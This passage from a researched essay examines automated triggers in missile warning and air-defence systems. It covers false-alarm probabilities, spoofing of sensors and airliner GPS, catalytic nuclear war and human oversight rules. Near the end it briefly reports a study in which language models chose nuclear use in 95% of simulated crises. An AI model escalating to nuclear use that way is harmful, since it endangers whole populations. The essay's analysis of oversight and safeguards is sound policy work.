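Steps short of a launch are easier to undo, as when American bomber crews shut down their engines in June 1980. But a rival may detect those steps and respond, whereas MCAS could crash the aircraft it was flying but could not set off MCAS on another. If a false alarm leads one country to raise its alert level, the other country's satellites may detect real preparations for war, and its leaders may raise their own alert. Each side's sensors are then accurately detecting the other's preparations. Johnson warns that moves of this kind during a crisis make each side more likely to misread the other and more tempted to strike first.

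### Too few attacks to learn from

Airlines produce a lot of safety data. Their trade association, IATA (2026), counted 51 accidents, eight of them fatal, among 38.7 million flights in 2025. With that much traffic, a fault that occurs on one flight in a million would appear about 39 times a year.

Engineers can also estimate how often missile warning systems raise false alarms. But with no large attack on record, they cannot measure how often the systems would miss one, or how likely an attack is on any given day.

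Sixty years without an attack set an upper limit on the daily chance of one. If that chance were a constant *r*, the probability of no attack in *N* days would be (1 − *r*)^*N*. Over 60 years, or about 21,900 days, that probability falls below 5% once *r* exceeds roughly 1 in 7,300. The record is therefore compatible with a daily chance of 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or almost zero. The real chance also varies with politics.

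Messmer (2025) raises this problem for machine learning in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the London think tank Chatham House. There is little data from nuclear crises to train a system on, and peacetime data may be a poor substitute. Coded logic needs no training data, but its designers still have to choose thresholds. They can test these against simulated attacks, but only against attacks they have imagined.

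### How likely is an alarm to be real?

The rarity of attacks also affects what an alarm means. Suppose, with invented numbers, that

- a real attack has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening on any day (*r*);
- each of two warning channels has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false alarm on any day (*f*); and
- a real attack always sets off both channels.

When one channel raises an alarm, the probability that the attack is real is close to

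*r* / (*r* + *f*) = 0.00001 / 0.00101 ≈ 1%.

The channel is right on 999 days out of 1,000, yet about 99% of its alarms are false.

A second channel can change this completely. When both raise an alarm, the probability becomes

*r* / (*r* + *F*), where *F* = *cf* + ((1 − *c*)*f*)² + *s*.

*F* is the daily chance of a false double alarm. The term *cf* is the part that comes from common-cause failures, where *c* is the share of each channel's false alarms that also affect the other. The squared term is the chance that independent failures coincide, and *s* is the chance that somebody forges an alarm on both channels. In the table, *c* is 5% in the last two rows, and *s* is 1 in 10,000 a day in the last row.

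| Evidence | Chance of a false alarm per day | Probability that the attack is real |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1 in 1,000 | about 1% |
| Two channels agree, all failures independent | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 91% |
| Two channels agree, 5% of failures shared | about 1 in 20,000 | about 16% |
| The same, with occasional forgery | about 1 in 6,600 | about 6% |

When both channels raise an alarm, an officer would see the same display in each of the last three rows. The rows differ in how the channels can fail, which the display does not show.

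Adding a third channel leaves the probability at about 6% if the shared causes and the forger can also affect that channel. If neither can, and the third channel has the same false alarm rate, agreement among all three raises the probability to about 98%.

The answer also depends heavily on the chance of an attack, which nobody can measure, so even engineers who knew the exact false alarm rate would not know what probability to give a president. With the last row's false alarm rate, the double alarm is less than 1% likely to be real if the daily chance of an attack is 1 in a million, but about 48% likely if that chance is 1 in 7,300.

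It is reasonable to take an alarm more seriously during a crisis, but that is also when a forger has most reason to act. If an attack became 100 times more likely, the 6% would rise to about 87%. If forgery also became 100 times more likely, the probability would be only about 9%.

### Readings that somebody chose

Comparing sensors works so well against independent faults because accidental errors rarely match. An adversary who understands the checks can choose inputs that pass them, and if one person controls both readings, their agreement is no longer independent evidence. For example, a monitor that rejects vanes more than 5.5 degrees apart offers no protection against two false readings that are 2 degrees apart.

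Xiang, Fulton and Chong (2021), in *Relational Analysis of Sensor Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied this with a simplified model of MCAS. They assumed that an attacker could give certain sensors any value, without considering how, and asked whether the attack could make a safe system unsafe. They only had to compare the system under attack with the same system without the attack, so they could leave out most of the aircraft's complicated flight behaviour.

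In their model of the original MCAS, the software used one of the two vanes, chosen at random in each control cycle. An attacker who controlled either vane could feed the software a false angle, so the design failed the test. They then added a comparison that set the angle to zero if the vanes disagreed. They proved that this version passed against an attacker who controlled only one vane, but offered no proof for an attacker who controlled both. They obtained a similar result for a car's anti-lock brakes, where a majority vote among three wheel-speed sensors protected against an attack on one.

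These proofs show that the attack adds no new danger, but the aircraft could still be unsafe without it. They also depend on zero being a harmless answer. An attacker who controls one vane can still make the readings disagree and stop MCAS from working, which matters little on an aircraft that can fly without it. If a missile warning system reported "no missiles" whenever its sensors disagreed, an attacker who controlled one sensor could hide a real missile attack.

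Under a voting rule, requiring more channels to agree makes it harder for an attacker to cause a false alarm but easier to hide a real event. If a system has *n* channels and acts when *k* of them report an event, an attacker must control *k* channels to cause a false alarm and *n* − *k* + 1 to hide a real event.

| Rule | Channels needed to force a false alarm | Channels needed to hide a real event |
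|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1 | 1 |
| Either of two | 1 | 2 |
| Both of two | 2 | 1 |
| Two of three | 2 | 2 |

The two numbers always add up to *n* + 1, so for a fixed number of channels, a rule that makes alarms harder to forge also makes real events easier to hide. A low failure rate in normal service is almost no guide to how many channels an adversary can reach, which is what matters here.

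### False satellite signals in airliners

Airliners already receive forged navigation signals. Their satellite navigation receivers, which mostly use the American GPS, calculate position and time from weak radio signals. Jamming drowns out those signals. Spoofing imitates them with false ones and is harder to notice, because the receiver may report a wrong position without any sign of trouble.

GPS spoofing affected about 1,500 flights a day in the summer of 2024, up from about 300 earlier that year, according to OPSGROUP's *Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), to which 950 pilots, controllers and other specialists contributed. Between 15 July and 15 August, spoofing affected 41,000 flights, most of them near the eastern Mediterranean or Russia.

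EASA counted about 6,000 spoofing incidents in 2025, a quarter of them during approach, according to an Aviation Week report summarised in RNT Foundation's *(Here to stay) Spoofing* (2026). The summary also quotes an estimate that spoofing happens 50 times more often than people report it, which would mean about 300,000 cases a year. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) uses aircraft data to measure losses of GPS signal, which rose from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025. These losses are not confirmed cases of spoofing, and a receiver can be spoofed without losing its signal.

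One serious effect is on the terrain warning system, which, like Auto-GCAS, relies on a calculated position and a stored map. A false position can cause the system to order a pull-up when no mountain is near, or to give no order when one is needed. Hunt's 2026 CNN report, *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, describes these false warnings sounding on aircraft at safe altitudes near conflict zones.

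In July 2024 EASA reported that some crews had responded to false terrain warnings by climbing steeply without coordinating with air traffic control. A sudden climb can take an aircraft towards traffic above it. OPSGROUP adds that while a crew is responding to a terrain warning, the collision-avoidance system does not give its usual instructions for avoiding other aircraft.

Clausnitzer (2024), in *GPS/GNSS Jamming/Spoofing*, a briefing for the FAA, said pilots must choose between ignoring the warning and carrying out a mandatory evasive manoeuvre that may be unnecessary. They cannot mute the warning or turn it down. The FAA's minutes, *GPS Interference*, record her point that pilots train to trust their instruments but now have to judge whether an alarm is false.

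False warnings can also lead people to discount true ones. OPSGROUP found that false ones had become so common that crews treated terrain warnings with suspicion and reacted more slowly. An FAA guide for pilots, quoted in RNT Foundation's *Updated GNSS Interference Resource Guide* (2026), lists mistrust of cockpit systems and delayed responses to alerts among the possible effects. Forged signals can therefore make a warning less useful without blocking it.

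OPSGROUP attributes nearly all the spoofing that affects airliners to states involved in regional conflicts, and found no case of anyone targeting a civilian aircraft directly. According to the FAA minutes, the main targets near Beirut and other Middle Eastern hotspots are probably drones. The airline experience is therefore good evidence of how much disruption forged signals can cause even when they aren't designed for the aircraft that receive them. It is weaker evidence of what a deliberate attack on an airliner would do, which could be worse.

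Spoofing an airliner's navigation can also mislead the people operating someone else's weapon. OPSGROUP shows the path of a spoofed aircraft that nearly entered Iranian-controlled airspace without clearance in September 2023, close to an active missile base. An air-defence crew there could have had an accurate radar track of an aircraft where it should not have been. Checking their own sensors for faults would not have told them why it was there.

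### What officials tell crews to do

In a January 2024 safety alert, reproduced by the American business aviation association (NBAA, 2024), the FAA advises operators to identify risky areas before take-off and check for official notices about them.

IATA tells crews in flight to compare the satellite position with ground-based radio beacons, inertial instruments and what they can see outside. They should also check their location with air traffic control before troubleshooting. If the satellite position is unreliable, crews should navigate by other means or ask controllers for headings to fly.

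The FAA updated its guide in March 2026. Ryan reports in *FAA Updates GNSS Interference Guide Months After First Release* that the guide advises crews to check the time against an independent source as well, prefer approaches that use ground-based equipment after a suspected event, and tell controllers at once. False data can remain in aircraft systems after the spoofing stops, so leaving the affected area may not solve the problem.

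EASA (2026) revised its bulletin on 3 July and added standard phrases for pilots and controllers. According to the bulletin, no cockpit alert identifies which kind of interference a crew is experiencing.

All these cross-checks rely on information that the false signal does not reach and on a safe default. Franklin (2026) notes in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post on EASA's website, that the aircraft "remains fully controllable" during interference. A crew cruising at 35,000 feet can check the instruments knowing that no mountain is that high. During an approach in cloud, the crew has much less time and cannot rule out terrain as easily. Officers watching for missiles are in a situation closer to the approach, but they have no equivalent of climbing to safety while they decide.

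### Provoking a war between two other states

A forger could come from outside the countries that would fight. In a *catalytic* nuclear war, a third party provokes two nuclear powers into attacking each other. During the Cold War, the main fear of this kind was that a small or new nuclear power would deliberately start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. In *‘Catalytic nuclear war’ in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy*, Johnson (2021) acknowledges that many considered the idea unworkable but argues that digital technology has made it more plausible.

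Johnson's mechanism is mainly psychological. Leaders in a crisis have too much information, too little time and a tendency to expect the worst. A third party could feed one side false evidence that the other was preparing to attack. It could also deceive both sides at once so that each blamed the other, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". He thinks AI makes such deception easier by producing convincing fake video and audio, and by helping attackers interfere with warning systems. People who trust automation too much may then fail to notice when it raises a false alarm or misses an event.

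Johnson's real example is much milder than his scenarios. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear weapons. Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter with a reminder that his country had them too, and Israel's defence ministry then pointed out that the story was false. The episode shows that a false report can draw a public reply from a minister, but not that one could start a war, since nobody seems to have moved any weapons.

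Most of Johnson's scenarios involve deceiving people, so applying them to coded logic is an inference. A provocateur could exploit a fixed rule more easily than a human commander's judgment, which is harder to predict. If a country's software raised the alert level of its forces whenever two channels reported more than 50 missiles, anyone who learned the rule would know what to fake and could expect the same response every time.

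An adversary can also exploit a predictable veto. If software dismissed any reported attack of fewer than ten missiles, an attacker who knew the rule could begin with nine. Such a rule might appeal to some officers because the small size of the reported attack helped Petrov recognise a false alarm in 1983. If software discarded whichever channel disagreed with the others, someone trying to provoke a military response could forge two channels out of three, making the software reject the one that correctly showed no attack.

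Keeping the rules secret would help only as long as they stayed secret. Varying them would make them harder to exploit, but also harder to test and to explain after a failure. Being easy to test and explain is one of the main advantages of coded logic.

### How hard would it be?

The best reply to Johnson is that a convincing false attack has to deceive two different kinds of sensor if the target country relies on dual phenomenology. To fake a missile attack, a third party would need to create false heat signals in satellite data, then matching radar tracks at the right moments, and keep up the deception while officers compared the sensors and telephoned one another. Johnson thinks less sophisticated groups probably could not attack early-warning systems today, although he expects AI to make such attacks easier. He also accepts that analysts might expose a fake, or that the accused country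 might disprove it through private channels.

Guest gave further reasons for doubt. Some nuclear forces use little technology that anyone could hack, and officials at workshops on AI and nuclear weapons seemed to think it would be crazy to let a machine make launch decisions. He guessed that AI makes nuclear war over the next 30 years about 30% more likely. He attributed about a fifth of that increase, or a relative increase of about 6%, to worse information, including hacked warnings and fake media. He said the figures were subjective and did not come from a model.

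These replies are convincing for a forged mass attack on a country with good satellites, radars and communications. In the earlier calculation, if such defences cut the chance of a forged double alarm from 1 in 10,000 a day to 1 in a million, the probability that an alarm is real returns to about 16%, and ordinary shared failures become a larger problem than forgery.

Layered sensors are less useful against a false report that an enemy is *preparing* to attack. In one of Johnson's scenarios, a third party floods social media with fake images of mobile missile launchers on the move. Warning satellites would detect no launch, but that would not contradict images that show only preparations. Disproving the story would take recent pictures of the launchers themselves, or a rival's assurance that frightened leaders were willing to believe.

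The danger is also greater where warning is short and safeguards are weaker. Johnson names North Korea, Pakistan and India as countries that may face more pressure to escalate, either because their command systems are less robust or because they believe their survival is at stake. A conventional air-defence battery is even more vulnerable. It may have one radar, a minute to decide and no other kind of sensor to check the radar against, and shooting down the wrong aircraft could start a crisis.

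## Should coded logic be allowed to fire, to veto or only to advise?

An air-defence crew with one radar and a minute to decide has no time to debate what its software may do, so someone must settle that beforehand. The software could fire by itself within narrow limits, block an action but never start one, advise a person who then decides, or act while a person can overrule it in either direction. Armed forces already use all four arrangements.

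### Letting software fire

The case for automatic fire is strongest at sea. A missile that skims the waves stays below the horizon until late, and a ship's radar can first detect it at a distance of roughly

*d* = 4.12(√*h*₁ + √*h*₂) kilometres,

where *h*₁ and *h*₂ are the heights of the radar and the missile above the water in metres. With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5, that is about 28 kilometres. A missile flying just below the speed of sound covers it in about 90 seconds, and a fast supersonic one in about 30.

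Many navies fit Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, as the last defence. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires at anything whose speed and course meet its criteria. Its range is only about 2 kilometres, so it has between two and seven seconds to respond, too little time for anyone to approve each burst. In January 2024 the American destroyer *Gravely* used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile about a mile away. In May 1987 the crew of the frigate *Stark* had left its Phalanx on standby when an Iraqi jet hit the ship with two missiles, killing 37 sailors.

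The objection is that such a gun will also fire at anything that resembles a missile. On 25 February 1991 the battleship *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx on the frigate *Jarrett* locked on to the chaff and fired, and four rounds hit *Missouri*, though luckily nobody was hurt.

Phalanx's false activations can kill, so it lacks one of the advantages that justify giving Auto-GCAS full control of a fighter. Its safety depends on its short range and on crews who switch it to automatic only when they expect an attack. Waiting until then also makes any given alarm more likely to be real, but a crew that waits too long may be hit before it switches the system to automatic, as the *Stark*'s was.

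Automatic fire is harder to justify for a missile battery that can reach aircraft tens of kilometres away, but even there it depends on the target. A short-range ballistic missile falls at about 1,700 metres a second and an airliner cruises at about 250, so a speed threshold can separate them with almost no overlap. A diving fighter and an anti-radiation missile are much more alike, and the British Tornado was shot down after being mistaken for one of these missiles.

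### Letting software only block

Nuclear weapons contain the best-developed vetoes. Besides locks that need a code, they have *environmental sensing devices*, which keep a weapon from arming until they detect physical conditions that only a real delivery should produce. A missile warhead, for example, must undergo the acceleration of a launch before it can arm. A warhead that falls off a truck should never arm, even if its wiring is badly damaged. These devices are mostly simple hardware, but like a coded veto, they can stop an action but not start one.

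Barriers against accidental detonation serve the "never" half of the always-never criteria for nuclear forces. Since 1968, the American standard has required the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation to stay below one in a billion over a weapon's life in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a crash or fire. Engineers can't test a million crashes, so they combine barriers. Two barriers that each fail in one accident in 1,000 meet the one-in-a-million standard only if they fail independently.

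The barriers weaken the "always" side, because they make a weapon less likely to work when it is needed. If each barrier also wrongly stays shut once in 1,000 uses, about one weapon in 500 will be a dud. A country with hundreds of weapons can accept that, since nearly all of them will still work.

A real physical condition can also be a misleading input. In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, with two hydrogen bombs on board. The break-up pulled out the pins that a deliberate release would have pulled. One bomb's parachute opened, its timers ran, and it went through most of the steps towards detonation. The bomb really was falling from an aircraft, so a device that sensed the fall could not distinguish the accident from a deliberate release. A switch that the crew had left on "safe" prevented the detonation. Later American designs accordingly require separate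 evidence of human intent as well as the right physical conditions.

### Is a veto the safe half of automation?

Even if software should never be allowed to fire, it can safely hold a veto inside a single weapon, where a wrong veto disables only that weapon. But a wrong veto on a whole warning network or air-defence battery can disable all of it at once, and may do so without anyone noticing.

This happened to a Patriot battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, on the same day that *Jarrett* hit *Missouri*. After a first radar detection, Patriot's software calculated where a real missile should appear next and looked only in that small region of sky. If it found nothing there, it discarded the detection as false, which was a sensible way to filter out radar noise.

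The calculation needed an accurate time. The computer counted in tenths of a second, which binary arithmetic cannot represent exactly, so each count lost about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for about 100 hours, or 3.6 million counts, and the error had grown to

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

An Iraqi Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. The software searched the wrong place and dismissed the real missile, which hit a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. Nobody had to approve the veto, and the crew had no alarm to override.

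An enemy that learns a veto's rule can also exploit it. If the software dismisses small attacks, for example, the enemy can keep its first strike just small enough to be dismissed.

The third danger is that leaders may loosen control over weapons if they fear that a safeguard will stop them from retaliating. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if an attack cut them off from him. A president who thought a computer might block a valid order would have a similar reason to spread authority more widely, although no software veto prompted Eisenhower's decision. People may also defeat the safeguard itself. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that the Air Force had set the unlocking code on its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros for years so that it would not delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had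 never used such a code.

A veto is therefore safest when it applies to one weapon, operators are told about it, and they still have other ways to respond. In a warning system, it would be better for software to advise operators, by marking an alarm as doubtful and showing the reason, than to delete the alarm.

### Letting software advise

The best argument for limiting software to advice is that a person may have information the software lacks. During the false alarms of 1979 and 1980, American officers could check the missiles on their screens against satellites and radars, which had detected nothing. Messmer adds that better analysis of warning data could give leaders more time to decide and to calm a crisis.

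Leaving the final decision to a person is a weaker safeguard when that person has too little time to check the computer's advice. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had the final decision but little to go on except the computer's label. Messmer cites similar concerns about Lavender, an Israeli system that identifies people as targets. Reportedly, it makes many errors and its operators have too little time to check its recommendations.

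The pace of recent wars makes this hard to fix. Peter Singer, a writer on military technology, reports in *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) that American forces struck more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, in which both sides used AI to find targets. That is about one target every four minutes, day and night. Many teams were working in parallel, so the rate doesn't show how long anyone spent on each target. But if software produces recommendations faster than people can check them, people will end up approving most of them, even if the rules say the software only advises.

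### Letting a person overrule software both ways

A person who can both stop the software and act without it can prevent a mistaken launch and can fire when the software wrongly fails to. The crew of an American warship with the Aegis system can let it engage targets that match criteria they have chosen, fire at a target it has not selected, or use a switch that prevents any missile from launching.

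People can overrule a machine that is right. In July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's recorded data correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members, who were supposed to be the safeguard, had reported it descending towards the ship, as an attacking fighter might.

Operators also need time to stop a weapon, just as the MAX pilots needed time to stop MCAS. *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on such weapons, defines an operator-supervised weapon as one whose operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Taken literally, this is a demanding test, which a missile would fail if it reached its target in ten seconds and its operators needed fifteen to recognise a mistake.

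Military thinking is moving from AI that advises humans towards AI that acts under human supervision. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, according to a Bloomberg story that NDTV published as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The new doctrine contrasts today's systems, in which a human starts the action, with future ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both statements can be true, because the official was describing current systems.

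Overruling the software can be made easier in one direction than the other. For example, one person could be enough to stop an engagement, while two could be required to start one against the software's advice. That suits an area crowded with friendly aircraft. The reverse might be reasonable on a ship under attack, where one nervous sailor who stops the guns could get the ship sunk.

### Six requirements a tester could check

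The airliner accident investigations suggest requirements for coded logic, whether it fires, vetoes or only advises. Nobody wrote these requirements for weapons, so applying them here is an inference, and some apply better than others.

Designers should first state which error they want to prevent. A tester would look for two written limits, one on how often the system may act wrongly and one on how often it may miss a real threat, because without them nobody can say whether the system passed. This requirement carries over completely from aviation to military triggers and takes almost no engineering work. The difficulty is political, since an official would have to sign a document stating how many friendly aircraft an air-defence system may be expected to shoot down.

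The requirement for independent evidence is harder to meet. A tester could feed false data into each sensor, computer and data link in turn, and check that no single one can cause a launch. NORAD in 1980 would have failed a milder version of this test, because one faulty chip could put false missiles on everyone else's screens. Nuclear warning systems should have to pass the full test. A battery with one radar can't, and adding a second kind of sensor costs money and causes a delay that might be fatal. A fair compromise would be to require outside confirmation only for tracks that could be piloted aircraft, and let the battery treat objects falling at ballistic speed as missiles on its own radar's evidence.

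The rule to *cap authority* changes most when it moves from aircraft to weapons. Boeing could limit MCAS to an amount of trim that pilots can counteract. A missile launch can't be limited in the same way, because the first shot may be the disaster. A cap can still limit how long a weapon stays in automatic mode, where it may fire and how many shots it may take before someone must renew its permission. These limits prevent a second mistake more reliably than a first. People can also die if 12 missiles arrive at a battery with permission for only four shots, so the crew need a quick way to renew that permission.

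Next, the software should not *act repeatedly on unchanged data*, as MCAS did each time it reset. A tester would check this by holding a false reading steady and counting the responses. For air defence, the rule has to allow for salvos. If an interceptor hits 70% of the time, two fired together will miss 9% of targets. Firing one, looking, and firing the second only if needed gives the same result with an average of 1.3 interceptors instead of two, but it takes longer. If there is no time for the second shot, 30% of targets get through. So it makes sense to let a battery fire two missiles at one target, but to require fresh evidence before it engages another target on the same classification. For nuclear alerts, the rule has little downside, and it would have been useful on 6 June 1980, when Strategic Air Command started its bombers' engines for the second time in a week over the same fault.

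Operators also need to *know the logic*. A tester can check this by asking them what the system will do in a given situation, including when its data are wrong, and comparing their answers with what it does. Before the Dhahran attack, the Army had warned Patriot crews that very long running times could cause problems, but had not told them how long was too long. Restarting the computer would have cleared the error. Disclosure means more people know something an enemy would like to learn, but crews can know that a filter exists, what it rejects and how to switch it off without knowing every threshold.

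The last requirement is to *measure how quickly people respond*, using ordinary crews who do not know that a fault is coming. If 5% of all crews would fail, the chance that *n* crews in a row succeed is 0.95ⁿ, which drops below 5% only when *n* reaches 59. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would fail takes 299 crews without a failure. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA took reassurance from a single crew. Simulators make it practical to test this many crews for an air-defence system that thousands of soldiers operate. Simulator results are less convincing for nuclear decisions, because very few people would ever make those decisions and no exercise reproduces the fear.

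### What the rules require when data are wrong

Directive 3000.09 applies to coded logic as well as learned models, because it defines an autonomous weapon by its function, which is to select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It also addresses false inputs by counting enemy deception as a cause of failure, as the 2012 version did, and by requiring realistic tests against adversaries who adapt.

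It also defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission, which does not mean "never engaging targets". This trade-off is sensible, but the public text does not specify the acceptable level.

The table compares the directive with a draft law that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished in June 2026. The last column is based on the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

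| Requirement | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee draft (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Name the error | Defines an unintended engagement but sets no rate | Requires enough robustness to minimise failures |
| Independent evidence | No general rule; senior reviewers check that someone will monitor changes in data inputs | No rule mentioned |
| Cap authority | Engagements must stay within a set time and area; otherwise the weapon must stop or ask its operator | Operators must be able to intervene, terminate and take manual control |
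| No repeated action on unchanged data | No specific rule | No rule mentioned |
| Operators know the logic | Understandable controls, feedback on status, and training in the system's limits | Monitoring data for controllers, and records of target-selection data and logic |
| Measured response times | Realistic testing, but no stated time | No rule mentioned |

The largest gap is that the fastest weapons can avoid the senior review. Operator-supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks are exempt if they target equipment and not people. They must still be tested, but the explicit check on data inputs is part of the senior review, so a system that acts within a few seconds on data from one radar can be fielded without that check. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons when the need is urgent.

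The directive also does not cover non-weapon systems, so it seems to leave out a missile-warning network, even one whose false alarm could lead to a launch.

The Senate draft would create a much-needed repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If a Patriot crew doubted a false symbol and held its fire, there would then be a record of it, and engineers could begin to estimate how often crews catch such errors. In mid-November 2026, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that Congress still had to negotiate and pass the bill.

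The rules on nuclear weapons focus on who decides. Section 1638 of the defence act for fiscal 2025 is a statement of policy that, in Singer's summary, calls for keeping a human in the loop. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, but their statement is not a treaty and has no means of verification. The Senate draft would go further by prohibiting the use of AI or autonomy for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It does not include the ban on AI in nuclear targeting that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed in a separate bill.

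These commitments are worth having, but none of the three sets a standard for the evidence that reaches the president. A president who ordered a launch because a faulty display showed 2,200 missiles could satisfy all three, since the decision would still be under full human control. Rules that cover only AI may also miss older automation, since a cheap chip produced that false reading in 1980 without any AI.

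Other governments describe human involvement differently. The British say "appropriate human oversight", NATO refers to "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and 42 states called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website. These phrases are clearer about who is responsible for a decision than about what that person must be able to check.

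### Pressure to move faster

The American directive may already be changing. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it by 3 September and review it every year, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The order's aims include removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", as quoted by the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would limit the risks if a revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. Tan (2026) adds, in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, that people still disagree on the more basic question of what counts as an autonomous weapon.

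A memo on counter-drone weapons that Hegseth signed on 28 September shows one way to speed up approval. It requires commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a system, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. That is right in principle, because a drone attack that kills a soldier while a defence awaits approval is a missed event.

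Another, riskier provision bars the services from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. A faulty input may come from a change outside the system, such as a new base with different radar reflections or more friendly aircraft. The provision's risk depends largely on whether such changes count as material. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that Hegseth issued a corrected copy in November, so some details of the first version may no longer hold.

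Monitoring after deployment is the other defence against changed inputs, and it looks weak. Congress's auditors surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results in October 2026. Officials on three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The office that helps teach the department's AI guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts. Ten projects are too few to describe the whole department, and some were at an early stage, but officials on every project should know whether their system will be monitored.

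### Would a learned model do better?

Coded logic can handle only the situations its designers imagined. In *Machine Learning Systems in Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Architecture*, US Navy officer Falcone (2019) gave this as a reason to use systems that learn from data. He proposed that they could identify false readings in warning systems and so prevent a technical fault from starting a crisis. In 1983, a model trained on enough satellite images might well have recognised sunlight on high clouds, which Soviet programmers had not foreseen.

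Falcone illustrates the idea with radiology, where a model learns from scans that experts have already labelled as showing cancer or not. Missile warning centres lack equivalent data, because their records contain false alarms and test launches but no large attack. A model that rejected every alarm would score perfectly on those records and be useless as a warning system. Training it on simulated attacks would again make it depend on what its designers could imagine.

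Another obstacle to handing nuclear decisions to AI, according to Singer, is that an opponent may be able to manipulate a model's inputs, a weakness that has proved very hard to remove. He also cites a King's College London study from early 2026 in which language models used nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. That result is a reason not to let such models decide, but it provides little evidence about false alarms, because the study tested how models behave in a crisis, not whether they can tell a real missile from a reflection.

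His main argument is political. He says no leader would give up the most important decision of their life to a machine, and points out that researchers examined more than 9,000 Chinese military procurement requests and found none for AI to make nuclear decisions. This is persuasive about the final order, but less reassuring about the screens the leader looks at, where a model could shape the decision without formally making it.

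Fixed coded rules work well as limits on a learned system. A rule can forbid firing outside a certain area or after a certain time, and engineers can test it thoroughly because it depends on few inputs. A false position reading would still defeat a limit on area, so the rule needs its own independent evidence. But fixed rules are poor at deciding whether a strange pattern is a missile, a cloud or a friendly jet. A learned model may be better at that, and the operator should receive its answer as a doubt or a suggestion, alongside the underlying data.

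AI is also starting to write coded logic. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 treat AI-generated code as unverified input and require a person to review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A reviewer can catch code that departs from its specification, but would probably have approved the original MCAS, whose code did what Boeing specified.
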